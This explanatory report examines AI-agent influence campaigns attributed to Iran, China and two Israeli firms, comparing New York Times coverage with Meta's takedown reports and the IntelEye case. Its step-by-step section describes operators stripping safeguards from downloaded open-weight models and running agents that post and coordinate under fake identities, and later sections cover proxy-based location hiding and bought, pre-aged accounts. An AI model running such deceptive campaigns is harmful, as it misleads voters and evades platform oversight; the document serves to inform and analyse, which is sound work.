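# How social media platforms and the US government responded to the AI-agent influence campaigns reported in September 2026

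## What the New York Times reported in September 2026

On 18 September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and two private companies in Israel had used AI agents to run networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents ran on Chinese AI models that anyone can download. US officials and researchers counted this among the first known cases in which agents running on Chinese models did nearly all the work of an influence campaign, according to *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), The Express Tribune's reprint of the Anadolu news agency's account of the article.

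An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. On social media, most rely on accounts with invented owners. A representative of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company defines influence operations as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre (testimony available on openparliament.ca). Governments run some of these operations, and companies run others for paying clients, a business known as influence-for-hire.

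Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) disclosed the removal of a very similar Iranian network on 27 August, 22 days before the Times article came out. Part of the known response was therefore to the campaigns themselves, not to press coverage of them, so the date of each step matters.

### AI agents and open-weight models

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to operate software and carry out a series of steps without a person specifying each one. The model itself only takes in text or images and produces text. The surrounding program gives it a goal and a description of the current situation, such as the contents of a web page with a comment box. The model outputs an action, such as typing a certain sentence into the box. The program performs that action, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or something blocks it. If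 a sign-up form rejects one username, the model can generate another in the next cycle. A chatbot can also write a comment, but a person has to log in, find the right post and paste the text. An agent can do those steps too, and one person can start hundreds of agents.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose files anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. News reports often call such models "open-source". The files contain the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its output. The relevant example here is DeepSeek, made by the Chinese company of the same name.

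By contrast, the companies behind better-known systems such as ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights and run the models on their own servers, which gives them a chance to notice abuse and close the abuser's account. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes how the company did this with two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Influence operators still use hosted models. *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, by the researcher Renée DiResta (2026), mentions Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

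A downloaded model runs on the operator's own hardware, so its maker receives no requests and has no account to close. Existing copies would keep working even if the maker took the files off its website. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Times that developers have less power to step in and stop misuse of open models because people can run them independently. This account of his remarks comes from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل* (2026). Daniel Adelson (אדלסון, 2026), in *"מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד": "צבא הבוטים" של איראן*, a story for the Israeli news site ynet, wrote that no technology company can "pull the plug".

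Downloading a model also changes which safeguards apply. Meta describes two layers for its own AI products. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, and separate filters check the model's inputs and outputs, even if someone gets around that training. A company that hosts a model can insist on both layers. Someone who downloads a model gets only the refusals built into the weights unless they install a filter, and they can weaken those refusals by training the model further.

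The fake accounts exist on the platforms' servers, so Meta, X or TikTok can remove them regardless of which model writes their posts. Because the model's maker can't intervene, the platforms are the main party still able to interrupt a campaign while it runs.

### How the campaigns worked, step by step

The most detailed English account of the article is The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Read together with the other coverage, it gives roughly this sequence:

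1. The operator downloads a Chinese open-weight model. Al Bayan names a particular model, DeepSeek, only for one of the Israeli companies.
2. The operator disables the model's safeguards. US officials said this happened "in a number of cases", in Al Bayan's wording, which leaves open whether the other operators had to disable anything. Adelson drops the qualification and has the operators removing the safety mechanisms outright.
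3. The operator builds agents on the altered model. The coverage speaks of hundreds of agents across the campaigns.
4. The agents get accounts. In the general description they open the accounts themselves, on all four platforms. IntelEye, the Israeli company that replied to the Times, said it had bought its accounts and then handed them to the agents.
5. The agents fill the profiles with posts about politics and current events, and comment on what other people post.
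6. The agents coordinate their messages across accounts.

The Express Tribune mentions agents "coordinating messaging and interactions online" but does not explain how they did it. A person might have written one brief for all the agents, or one agent might have passed instructions to the rest. The two methods would leave different traces for an investigator and imply quite different amounts of human work.

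It is also unclear how much of the work people still did. It seems that the agents took over most of the routine labour and people decided what the campaign was for. Someone still had to choose the target, prepare the model and, in IntelEye's case, pay for the accounts. Some coverage suggests that people did less. Adelson writes of "completely autonomous" campaigns, The Express Tribune says the agents were involved in "nearly the entire process", and The Jerusalem Post says they were involved in every stage.

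### The four campaigns

| Campaign | Target | Platforms | Reported size | Who attributed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | US audiences | Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok (listed for the campaigns as a group) | Nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026 | US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers, who traced it to state-backed actors |
| China | No detail | The same group list | No detail | The same investigators, who traced it to state-backed actors |
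| IntelEye (Tel Aviv) | Israeli users discussing the general election due in October 2026 | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X | About 1,000 working accounts by the company's count; "thousands" according to The Express Tribune | Two people familiar with the Israeli campaigns; the company confirms using agents and disputes the purpose |
| Second Israeli firm | No detail | The same group list | No detail | US intelligence and cybersecurity experts, who traced it to a private company |

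The Iranian campaign is described in the most detail. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in big cities. According to The Express Tribune, they shared memes, took an anti-Republican stance and tagged politicians and reporters. Al Bayan reports that the officials and researchers who spoke to the Times found the Iranian operation the most worrying of the four. These details don't show how many accounts Iran ran. The 80,000 figure is a count of followers and doesn't show how many people read the posts or changed their minds because of them.

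Former employees of NSO Group founded IntelEye in 2023, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report *Çin, İran ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla sosyal medyada etki kampanyaları yürüttüğü iddia edildi*. NSO Group makes the Pegasus spyware and is under US sanctions. IntelEye's agents replied to posts about the election and published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye calls the exercise defensive research.

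According to Anadolu Agency, the Times gave no detail on the scope of the Chinese campaign and said only that it had tried similar methods. Al Bayan likewise reports US officials as saying that China "tested" the techniques. That test could have involved a handful of accounts or a few thousand, and could have targeted any audience. This evidence doesn't show that China ran a campaign like Iran's. All four operators reportedly used Chinese models, but anyone can download those, so using one is not evidence of Beijing's involvement.

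The second Israeli firm is nearly as obscure. The Express Tribune and Anadolu Agency both report that two private companies were involved but describe only IntelEye.

### The evidence behind the article

Most of the story relies on people the Times did not name, whom Anadolu Agency describes as security researchers and US officials who asked for anonymity. The link between IntelEye and one of the Israeli campaigns comes from two people familiar with those campaigns, and the Times gave neither their jobs nor their countries. The coverage includes no account names, web addresses or other technical traces that would let others check the attribution to Iran or China. The anonymous officials may well be right, and intelligence agencies can see things that outsiders cannot, but their governments have interests in the matter.

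Two outside experts, Chan and Kyle Crichton, spoke under their own names. Crichton, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Times that agent-led campaigns would probably become more common as the technology spreads. He said that agents add scale and can also "blend in and look more like a human user". Both experts discussed what the technology makes possible, and in the remarks that the coverage relays, neither claims to have examined the accounts or to know who ran them.

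IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, confirmed on the record that the company used agents on real platforms, though its motive is disputed. That use is the best-supported fact in the article, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing experiment. The account of the Iranian campaign also has some independent support, since Meta had described a network with matching personas and almost the same number of followers. The claims about China and the second Israeli firm come only from the unnamed investigators.

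Al Bayan reported in its headline that US intelligence had dismantled an Iranian network of agents, but its article describes no such event. Other outlets reported only that US agencies had investigated and traced the campaigns.

The same officials and researchers described the operations as "relatively crude", according to The Express Tribune. Al Bayan reports that security researchers called them still fairly primitive and important mainly as a sign of where such operations are heading. Sellek told the Times that IntelEye's agents, which left comments to boost engagement, had not been very successful. DiResta considers it an open question whether campaigns of this kind change public opinion at all, even when AI makes them larger and better.

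### What was new

Influence operations were already using AI before September 2026. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its tools to write social media comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, make cartoons and debug code (Michigan Public, 2024). In August 2025 Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. By August 2026 Meta had identified some form of generative AI in every network of fake accounts described in its threat report.

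In those earlier cases, AI mostly produced material, and people or simple scripts posted it. In the campaigns the Times described, agents also obtained or operated the accounts, replied to other users and kept the messages consistent. Because the agents ran on downloaded models, no AI company could see the activity and stop it.

This was more an early sign than a general shift. Meta wrote in August that it had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale" by hostile actors, and the Times article does not really contradict that. The US contractor Two Six Technologies studied inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major increase over the three years. IntelEye's 1,000 or so working accounts look modest by comparison. Two Six's report, *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, concludes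 that the Russian and Chinese operators were not widely using agents to create accounts and were putting old accounts to new uses. It suggests that the operators may lack the skill to use agents this way, or that X may be well enough protected against it.

### Timeline

- 27 August 2026: Meta publishes its threat report, which includes the removal of an Iranian network aimed at the United States. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) carries the news the same day, along with a Meta spokesperson's statement that the company had shared information with US law enforcement.
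- 18 September 2026: The New York Times publishes its article on the four campaigns. Ynet and Al Bayan report on it within hours.
- 19 September 2026: Anadolu Agency and The Jerusalem Post publish their accounts, with IntelEye's denial that it runs influence campaigns.
- 5 October 2026: DiResta's analysis of AI in influence operations appears in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.
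- October 2026: The month set for Israel's general election, the subject of the IntelEye accounts' posts.
- 3 November 2026: The US midterm elections, which Adelson had named as Washington's chief worry about the new technique, take place 46 days after the Times article.

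## What Meta removed and how it matches the reported campaigns

The Iranian accounts in the Times article had probably been offline for at least three weeks when the article appeared. In its report of 27 August, Meta described a small Iranian network that closely fits the Times's description and a much larger Israeli network that fits less well. It listed no Chinese influence network. The report mainly covers Meta's work in the first half of 2026, so the removals may have come months before publication, but Meta did not date them individually.

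### How a Meta takedown works

Meta bans coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), its term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people about who they are. The company bases its decisions on the deception, regardless of what the accounts post or whether the operators are foreign or domestic. People in Iran who run a group of accounts posing as San Diego students therefore break the rule, even though a real student there could post the same memes mocking Republicans without breaking it. This means Meta doesn't have to decide which political opinions are acceptable, and it can act against a network that argues both sides of a question, as IntelEye's agents reportedly did with Netanyahu.

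Very few fake accounts go through a CIB investigation. In a filing under the European Union's disinformation code, Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Automated systems handle most of these accounts. They often remove an account within minutes of its creation, according to Meta's testimony to the Canadian committee (openparliament.ca). CIB investigations target operators who get past those systems, and they depend much more on people.

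An investigation may start when Meta's own staff notice something suspicious or when another company passes on a tip, as OpenAI did with one of the Russian networks in the August report. Investigators then look for other accounts under the same control as the first suspicious ones. They use behavioral signals (how accounts act and connect) and technical evidence such as the operators' IP addresses.

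Meta tries to find a whole network before removing any of it, because an operator who loses one account learns that Meta is looking and can change how the others behave. In its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta gave its aim as removing "the entirety of adversarial networks". Some operators prepare for losses. In August Meta described an Iranian network, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan, whose operators kept reserve accounts and used separate devices for each of their fake news brands, so investigators who found one brand would not automatically have found the rest.

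In the takedown, Meta removes the network's accounts, advertisements, and any groups or Pages, which are Facebook's public profiles for organisations and brands. Meta then publishes threat indicators, the technical details of a network that can help others find it, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta can delete accounts only from its own services, so other platforms have to search for the network themselves and decide what to do about it.

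After that, Meta watches for the same operators coming back, which they often do. Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian influence campaign that Meta tracks, suddenly went quiet in late January 2026. It returned in March with the same tactics, this time targeting Hungary before an election. By late May its operators had gone back to French and German audiences. "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them," Meta wrote of its work in general. Meta removed the Iranian accounts it found, but the people who ran them can open or buy more.

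### The Iranian network aimed at Americans

Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that it traced to Iran. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They used these personas to run meme accounts on civic subjects, with posts about American politics, immigration and the Israel-Palestine conflict. Some of the posts were anti-Republican.

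The operators also tagged real journalists and politicians, hoping to produce content with them. Axios reported that they sent direct messages to prominent political figures and news outlets for the same purpose. A Meta spokesperson said none of these attempts succeeded.

To hide their location, the operators connected only through proxy or hosting addresses in the United States and Canada. Because a proxy passes on someone else's traffic, Instagram's servers would have recorded its North American address instead of the operator's own. A simple check of where the "student in San Diego" was logging in from would therefore not have raised suspicion. Meta wrote that an internal investigation uncovered the accounts but did not explain what led to their discovery.

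About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Axios attributed this following to the meme accounts, which suggests that the invented Americans were mostly used to run and promote them. That is a large audience for 35 accounts, but another operation in the August report, run from France and Spain and probably on behalf of Russian individuals, had about 184,200 followers on its Pages. A Russian network in the same report, which had an invented think tank, had only about 200 followers on its Pages and 200 on Instagram.

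It is much harder to tell how many people the Iranian posts influenced. Meta estimated that the campaign had "moderate" reach, and the spokesperson told Axios that engagement was "meaningful but limited". Neither description included figures for views, comments or shares. Axios considered the breadth of engagement notable because state-backed campaigns usually attract little, but it described the tactics as not especially new.

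Meta had shared information with US law enforcement by 27 August, so at least some American authorities knew about the network before the Times article. Axios did not name an agency.

### How closely it fits the Times's account

| Feature | Iranian campaign in the Times, as other outlets relayed it | Iranian network in Meta's August report |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Americans | Americans |
| Personas | Ordinary people in big US cities | Activists, students and designers in Washington, San Diego, Atlanta and similar cities |
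| Methods | Memes; tagging journalists and politicians | Memes; tagging journalists and politicians |
| Political line | Anti-Republican | Anti-Republican, with posts on immigration and the Israel-Palestine conflict |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 |
| Period | Active in the first half of 2026 | In a report mainly on the first half of 2026 |
| Platforms | Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, listed for all the campaigns together | Facebook and Instagram |
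| Operator | State-backed | "Actors in Iran" |
| Use of AI | Agents did nearly all the work, according to a description of the campaigns as a group | AI generated some of the content |

These are very probably the same accounts. It would be quite a coincidence if Iran had run two networks in the same six months with the same kind of personas, the same habit of tagging journalists and almost exactly the same number of followers. The follower count alone would not be enough to show this, because another Iranian network in the same Meta report, aimed at Azerbaijan, had about 77,200 Instagram followers. Someone matching only by country and audience size could almost have picked that one instead.

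The two follower figures are so close that the Times's sources may have used Meta's count. If the Iranian operators had also built an audience on X or TikTok, a total for all four platforms should have been higher. Meta mentioned activity on other platforms in most of its August case studies but not in this one. Because both reports may rely on the same Meta investigation, their agreement is weaker confirmation than a match between independent sources would be.

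Meta's takedown may also be what lies behind Al Bayan's unsupported headline about US intelligence dismantling the network.

Meta and the Times's sources differ on who was responsible. Meta found links to people in Iran but did not claim that the Iranian state employed or directed them. The US officials and researchers called the campaign state-backed. They may have had evidence that Meta lacked, but Meta's report doesn't support the claim of state backing.

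The larger difference is that Meta did not report any use of agents. It wrote only that AI had generated some of the content, and Axios gave memes as an example. The case study does not describe software that opened accounts, chose posts to answer or kept a conversation going. Meta described automated commenting in some detail elsewhere in the same report, so the omission here is some evidence that this network did not use agents. The network's size also gives little reason to assume automation, since a few people could run 35 accounts by hand.

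Several explanations could reconcile the two accounts. Meta can see what an account does on its servers, but not what software the operator's computer is running. If an agent controls an ordinary browser through a proxy and at a human pace, Meta might recognise the account as fake without learning that an agent was behind it. US agencies might have had evidence of the software from another source. Or Meta might have known about the agents and chosen not to publish that information.

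It is also possible that agents did less in the Iranian campaign than the coverage implies. The claims of hundreds of agents and near-total automation come from a general description of four campaigns, and none of the outlets that relayed it gave a number of agents for Iran. There is good evidence that Meta removed the Iranian accounts, but the claim that agents ran them depends on the Times's unnamed sources.

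### An earlier Iranian network

In the last quarter of 2025, Meta removed another Iranian network aimed at Americans, and it disclosed the case on 11 March 2026. That network is a useful comparison, but it cannot be the one in the Times article, whose accounts were active in the first half of 2026.

According to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026), Meta removed about 300 accounts and pages belonging to an Iranian influence operation. The operation began on X in 2024 and spread to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Its personas included a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist, each with a detailed backstory and several AI-generated profile photos. They built relationships with American users before introducing political messages, mostly criticizing Israel and US policy in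 the Middle East. The operators also created media brands that appeared to be grassroots and mixed political messages with general news.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes two tiers of accounts. "Creators" were developed personas that produced the posts, and "amplifiers" spread them. Meta noticed that the accounts were coordinating and found links to Iranian operations it already knew about. By then, about 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, but real users had barely engaged with them.

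| Network | Disclosed in 2026 | What Meta removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, aimed mainly at Americans | 11 March | About 300 accounts and pages | About 41,000 on Instagram |
| Iranian, aimed at Americans | 27 August | 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| Iranian, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 27 August | 15 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 96 Instagram accounts | About 77,200 on Instagram and 23,600 on Pages |
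| Iranian, aimed at five African countries | 27 August | 23 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 1 group and 11 Instagram accounts | About 12,800 on Pages, 4,200 on Instagram and 400 in the group |
| Israeli, aimed at eight countries | 27 August | 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts | About 248,000 on Instagram and 32,500 on Pages |

The network from the August report had nearly twice the following of the one from March, with roughly an eighth of the accounts. This suggests that account numbers are a poor guide to a campaign's audience. A few popular meme pages can attract more people than hundreds of carefully written characters. The comparison also complicates the idea that agents are dangerous mainly because they allow more accounts, since the operation that the Times's sources connect with agents was by far the smaller of these two Iranian operations.

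Meta did not describe the August network as a revival of the earlier one, although the same report attributed some Russian accounts to repeat offenders. It also did not say when the August network began. At a press briefing in March, David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, said the company had seen no significant new influence campaigns tied to the recent fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States. The Record quoted him as saying that such operations "don't usually appear overnight". The meme accounts could have been an early product of that conflict or could already have been running when he spoke.

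### The Israeli network

The Israeli case in the August report is much closer to the automation the Times described. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and concluded that they belonged to an influence-for-hire operation, probably with several clients. The operators also used TikTok, X and their own websites. They targeted France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States.

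The messages varied from place to place, as expected from a business with different customers. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the operators created brands that criticised candidates and warned of the "Islamization" of the country. They spread partisan material in Togo and Gabon and anti-government messages in Iran and Angola. A small group of automated accounts commented on the New York mayoral campaign.

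The operators called their main technique "Mother-Child". The "mothers" were the main accounts, which posed as local news sources, religious organisations, civic brands or political activists. The "children" were clusters of cruder fake accounts that commented on the mothers' posts. The operators used them to increase organic reach, the number of people who see a post without paid promotion. The network spent about $100 on advertising, yet about 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts.

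The operators connected their software to an AI platform's API, which lets one program send requests to another company's system over the internet. The software could send the text of a post to the model, receive a fitting comment, and publish it from one of the fake accounts. This made the accounts more useful, because a language model can write a different comment each time and refer to the actual post, whereas older bots often repeat the same few phrases and are easy to spot.

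Meta did not say whether the model made any decisions beyond writing the comment, so it is unclear whether this was an AI agent. If a programmer had fixed the whole sequence in advance and the model only wrote the comment, the system was a conventional bot with AI-generated text. If the model also decided which posts to answer, or what to do when a login failed, the system would be an agent. Meta called the accounts automated and wrote that operators were beginning to use AI as part of their infrastructure, but it did not call this network agentic.

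The Jerusalem Post's story on the Times article quoted some of that language, including the phrase about systems that work "with minimal human intervention". In Meta's report, the passage comes directly after the Israeli example and is a general conclusion about several networks. Meta did not apply it specifically to the Iranian accounts, but readers of the news coverage could easily have taken it as confirmation that agents ran the Iranian campaign.

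#### Was this one of the two Israeli campaigns in the Times?

At first glance, IntelEye seems the most likely match for the network Meta removed. It is an Israeli company that used automated accounts to comment on posts, and it reported having about 1,000 working accounts. The network Meta removed included 1,044 Instagram accounts and operated on the same four platforms as IntelEye.

The details match poorly, however. IntelEye's agents commented on Israel's election, but Israel is not among the eight countries Meta listed. Meta described an established business that tailored messages to each region, whereas IntelEye describes an experiment whose comments did little to raise engagement. That limited effect is hard to reconcile with 248,000 Instagram followers. The account totals are not really comparable, because IntelEye's 1,000 covers all four platforms, while Meta removed 1,259 accounts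 from Facebook and Instagram alone.

The countries and the clients are better evidence than the use of an API that IntelEye and Meta's network were separate. Using an API suggests that the model was not running on the operator's own computers, whereas the Times's sources said that the campaigns generally ran models that way. But DeepSeek, the model that IntelEye used, is also available through an API, and Meta did not name the AI platform in its case.

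The second Israeli firm could be the company behind Meta's network, but the coverage doesn't name the firm or its targets, so there is almost nothing to compare. One small hint is in *NYT: Китай, Иран и Израиль строят автономные армии ботов для сетевой пропаганды*, a story by Irina Zhukovskaya (Жуковская, 2026) for the Russian-language site IsraelInfo. She wrote that the Times had noted Israel's appearance in Meta's latest report. The newspaper may have been referring to one of the two campaigns it reported, or only giving background on Israel's influence industry. Either way, the remark isn't enough to identify the firm.

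### No match for the Chinese campaign

None of the influence networks in Meta's August report came from China. The company did act against two Chinese firms in the same period, but they specialised in intercepting network traffic and appear in a separate chapter on commercial surveillance.

The Times's sources may still be right. The Chinese campaign, whose scope is unknown, may have been too small for a case study or may have run mostly on X or TikTok. Meta's automated systems may also have deleted the accounts as ordinary fakes without anyone connecting them to a Chinese operation. Meta referred to the networks it had "disrupted and shared in this report", which allows for others that it disrupted but did not describe.

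Meta has so far published no takedown that corresponds to the Chinese campaign. It has counted 14 CIB networks from China since it began reporting, compared with 41 from Iran and 53 from Russia. The March report included a Chinese network that asked people in Taiwan to submit complaints about domestic affairs, according to Meta's summary. The summary does not mention agents, and Meta disclosed the case half a year before the Times article.

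### What Meta said once the article was out

Apparently in reply to the Times, Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts linked to the IntelEye operation, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a Moneycontrol story that ChinaTechNews republished on 19 September. Meta described the operation as a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms.

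The statement, as the story relays it, gives no date or number of accounts. The removals could have taken place well before 18 September, and the wording suggests that at least some had. "Most" also implies that Meta knew of accounts it had not removed, or that it did not claim to have found them all. That falls short of the complete removal it aims for in a CIB case. It isn't clear whether Meta treated IntelEye as a CIB case or dealt with the accounts under its ordinary rules against fake profiles. Either the use of those ordinary rules or a removal in July or later would explain why no network aimed at Israeli voters appears in the August report.

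News of a much larger removal came on 3 December. Price (2026), in *Meta and feds target West African sextortion networks*, reported that Meta had removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months. Meta suspected their owners of blackmailing teenage boys and young men with sexual images for money, so the figure should not be added to any count of influence accounts.

Meta now publishes threat reports twice a year, and it released its 2026 reports in March and August. On that schedule, the next report would appear in early 2027. It would normally cover CIB cases from the second half of 2026, including any that Meta found in the weeks before the midterm elections on 3 November.

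## IntelEye and the trade in ready-made accounts

Of the four reported operators, only IntelEye has responded publicly. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, acknowledges that the company ran AI agents on real social networks, but he calls the work defensive research. He also says the company bought its accounts instead of having the agents open them.

### The company

IntelEye monitors the dark web, according to *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, an article on the news site The Intercept (Gee, 2024). The dark web is the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software, and criminals use it to trade stolen data.

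IntelEye's ownership is unclear. In April 2024 an Israeli newspaper reported that one of the company's co-founders had named Shalev Hulio as an investor. Hulio was chief executive of NSO Group until he resigned in August 2022. Another IntelEye official later told Gee that Hulio was not a shareholder, and refused to clarify further.

Sellek called this project "defensive", but Gee described IntelEye's overall work as "direct, offensive intelligence work", some of it done at the request of the Israeli government. Those requests do not show that the election accounts were a government project, and according to Zhukovskaya, the Times's sources said that the Israeli companies were private and had no connection to the state.

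This background is consistent with either side's claims. A company that watches criminal forums has an interest in how fake accounts get past a platform's checks, and it probably has the skills to run such accounts for a customer.

### Two accounts of one operation

| | The Times's investigation, as other outlets relayed it | Sellek |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | Roughly 1,000 in operation | 10,000 bought, about 1,000 of them working |
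| Origin of the accounts | Agents created them | IntelEye bought them and gave agents control |
| Activity | Comments on Israel's election, for and against Netanyahu | Comments on posts, meant to boost engagement |
| Purpose | To influence political discussion | To learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and to improve detection |
| Result | No figure | Not very successful |

Both sides say AI agents posted comments under false identities on live platforms. Both put the number of working accounts at about 1,000, though the Times may have taken that figure from Sellek. They disagree about where the accounts came from and, above all, about the purpose.

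Most of the coverage says the agents opened the accounts themselves, but Sellek says his company bought them. His version is more believable on this point because he knows how the company got its accounts, and buying them is no more flattering than creating them. An investigator who sees hundreds of accounts start posting in the same style could easily assume that the software had also opened them. Adelson wrote that the company used agents to "take over" a thousand accounts, which could suggest hacking but also fits buying the accounts and then handing them to the agents.

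### Nine in ten accounts did not work

If both of Sellek's figures are right, about nine in ten of the accounts IntelEye bought were unusable, so each working account cost about ten times the price of a single account. At a hypothetical price of $1 each, IntelEye would have spent $10,000 to get 1,000 usable accounts. The coverage does not give the real price.

There are several possible reasons for such a high failure rate:

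- **The platforms blocked them.** An account that has sat idle for months and then logs in from another country, on a new device, and starts commenting on Israeli politics looks suspicious. Platforms may have locked many of the accounts at the first login or after a few comments.
- **The stock was already dead.** A seller might deliver accounts that a platform had disabled, or sell the same account to several buyers. Buyers in this market can't easily complain to anyone.
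- **The agents failed.** A login can trigger a request for a code sent to a phone or an email address. If IntelEye did not control that phone or address, its agents would have been stuck.
- **The test was small.** IntelEye might have set up about 1,000 accounts and left the rest unused. The Jerusalem Post reports that only about 1,000 were "operational", which could mean that the others were broken or that nobody had switched them on.

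If the platforms blocked 9,000 accounts, their defences stopped most of the operation but still let 1,000 fake accounts through. If the accounts were already unusable when they were delivered, the figure mainly reflects how honest the sellers were. A small test would not be evidence about the defences or the sellers. The available evidence doesn't settle which of these happened, and more than one may have. The platforms could probably answer much of the question by checking their records for when and why they disabled each account.

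### Can a test on real voters be research?

Sellek told the Times that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and that it was studying the abuse of poorly protected models to make it easier to spot.

There is a reasonable case for this. A company that hosts its own model can study misuse in its records, but nobody has such records for a copy of DeepSeek running on a private computer. Someone who wants to know whether agents built on it can pass as people has to build some and test them. A mock social network would lack the real platforms' defences, so a test there would not show whether those defences work. IntelEye's accounts also argued both for and against Netanyahu, which would make little sense for a client who wanted one side to win. And a company advertising an influence product would have good reason to boast about its results, but Sellek said the agents had not done very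 well.

The two-sided posting is weaker evidence than it appears, however, because an operator who wanted to inflame an argument, or build accounts that both camps trusted, would also post on both sides. So would a company preparing a demonstration for future customers. No public evidence shows that IntelEye had a client for this work, but it could have lacked one whether it was doing research or developing a product.

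The choice of subject is a bigger problem for the research explanation. A general test of whether agents can avoid detection could have used comments about football or cooking. A study of political misuse would need political material, but IntelEye could have had its agents argue under posts from accounts it controlled. Instead, the agents joined a real debate before an election. The people who read the comments had not agreed to take part and had no way of knowing that a program had written them.

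Researchers who experiment on people without telling them beforehand usually have to justify it to someone else and tell the participants afterwards. IntelEye could strengthen its case considerably by producing a plan written before the test, evidence that it had warned the platforms, or a report of its findings, but the coverage mentions none of these. Sellek's explanation became public in response to a newspaper investigation, and Meta's statement about the accounts does not indicate that the company knew of a test.

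IntelEye's staff quite possibly wanted to learn something and had no political aim, which would make the project a test in the ordinary commercial sense. But without a published method or results, outsiders can't check what anyone learned from it, and it is hard to see what would justify using voters as subjects without their knowledge.

IntelEye could be truthful about its motive and still have broken the rules of the services it used. Meta, X and TikTok all prohibit fake accounts used to deceive others, and Meta and X also prohibit buying and selling accounts. TikTok's ban on deceptive accounts would apply once an agent began posting under an invented identity, if not earlier. Good intentions would not exempt a network from Meta's rule against deception.

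### Why operators buy accounts

A new account is easier to suspect than an old one. *בוטים, פייק והשפעה על הבחירות*, a ynet story of 23 August (Turgeman and Wullman, 2026), described a network that the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter had exposed earlier that month. In Facebook groups for Jerusalem residents, its fake profiles promoted a candidate who went on to lose in the primaries of Likud, Netanyahu's party. When one profile posted, the others quickly added praise. Most of the profiles had opened shortly before the primaries. They used AI-generated photos, had almost no personal activity, and were mainly friends with each other.

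Those operators might have hidden the most obvious of these clues by buying accounts that were already a year or two old. Buying also lets an operator skip the checks that platforms make at sign-up. A platform can look at details such as the name, device and internet connection, and can notice if hundreds of similar registrations arrive together. The seller deals with those checks, then sells the usernames and passwords of the accounts that pass. The platform can still catch these accounts later.

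Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the August report that also disclosed the Iranian network, states that the company disabled about 575,000 ready-made Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. Nearly all were dormant, having posted little or nothing and made few connections. Meta concluded that the operator had used scripts to create them in bursts, then stored them so they would look older and more legitimate. It called such accounts "pre-aged inventory".

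Dormant accounts are difficult to find because most detection relies on activity such as posting, commenting and adding friends. Meta found these accounts partly through their names. Software had apparently generated Hindi names in combinations that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use. The accounts' registration details also differed from those of normal sign-ups. Meta disabled the accounts before they could start contacting people.

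Meta believes one group probably made the accounts for others to use, although it could not rule out a single operator doing both. Separate groups would fit a wider pattern in the report. Meta wrote that the actors it investigates "increasingly resemble markets rather than campaigns", with influence operators paying freelancers and contractors for parts of the work. Someone running a campaign this way does not need to know how to get thousands of accounts through sign-up.

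The 575,000 accounts in stock in Pakistan could have filled IntelEye's order more than 57 times over. Even if nine in ten had failed after sale, more than 57,000 would have been left. But the stock equaled only about 0.05 percent of the 1.1 billion fake accounts that Meta acted against on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. The stored accounts were valuable because they had lasted long enough to be stored.

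Nothing connects IntelEye to the Pakistani accounts. Meta classified those accounts under its fraud rules as stock for scams and did not describe them as part of an influence operation. They were all on Facebook, whereas IntelEye's agents worked on four platforms. The coverage doesn't identify IntelEye's seller or explain how the seller got the accounts. Some of the accounts IntelEye bought may have belonged to real people, since Meta says scammers prepare by breaking into existing accounts as well as by creating and ageing new ones. If IntelEye did buy stolen accounts, their owners were victims of its test, along with the people who read the comments.

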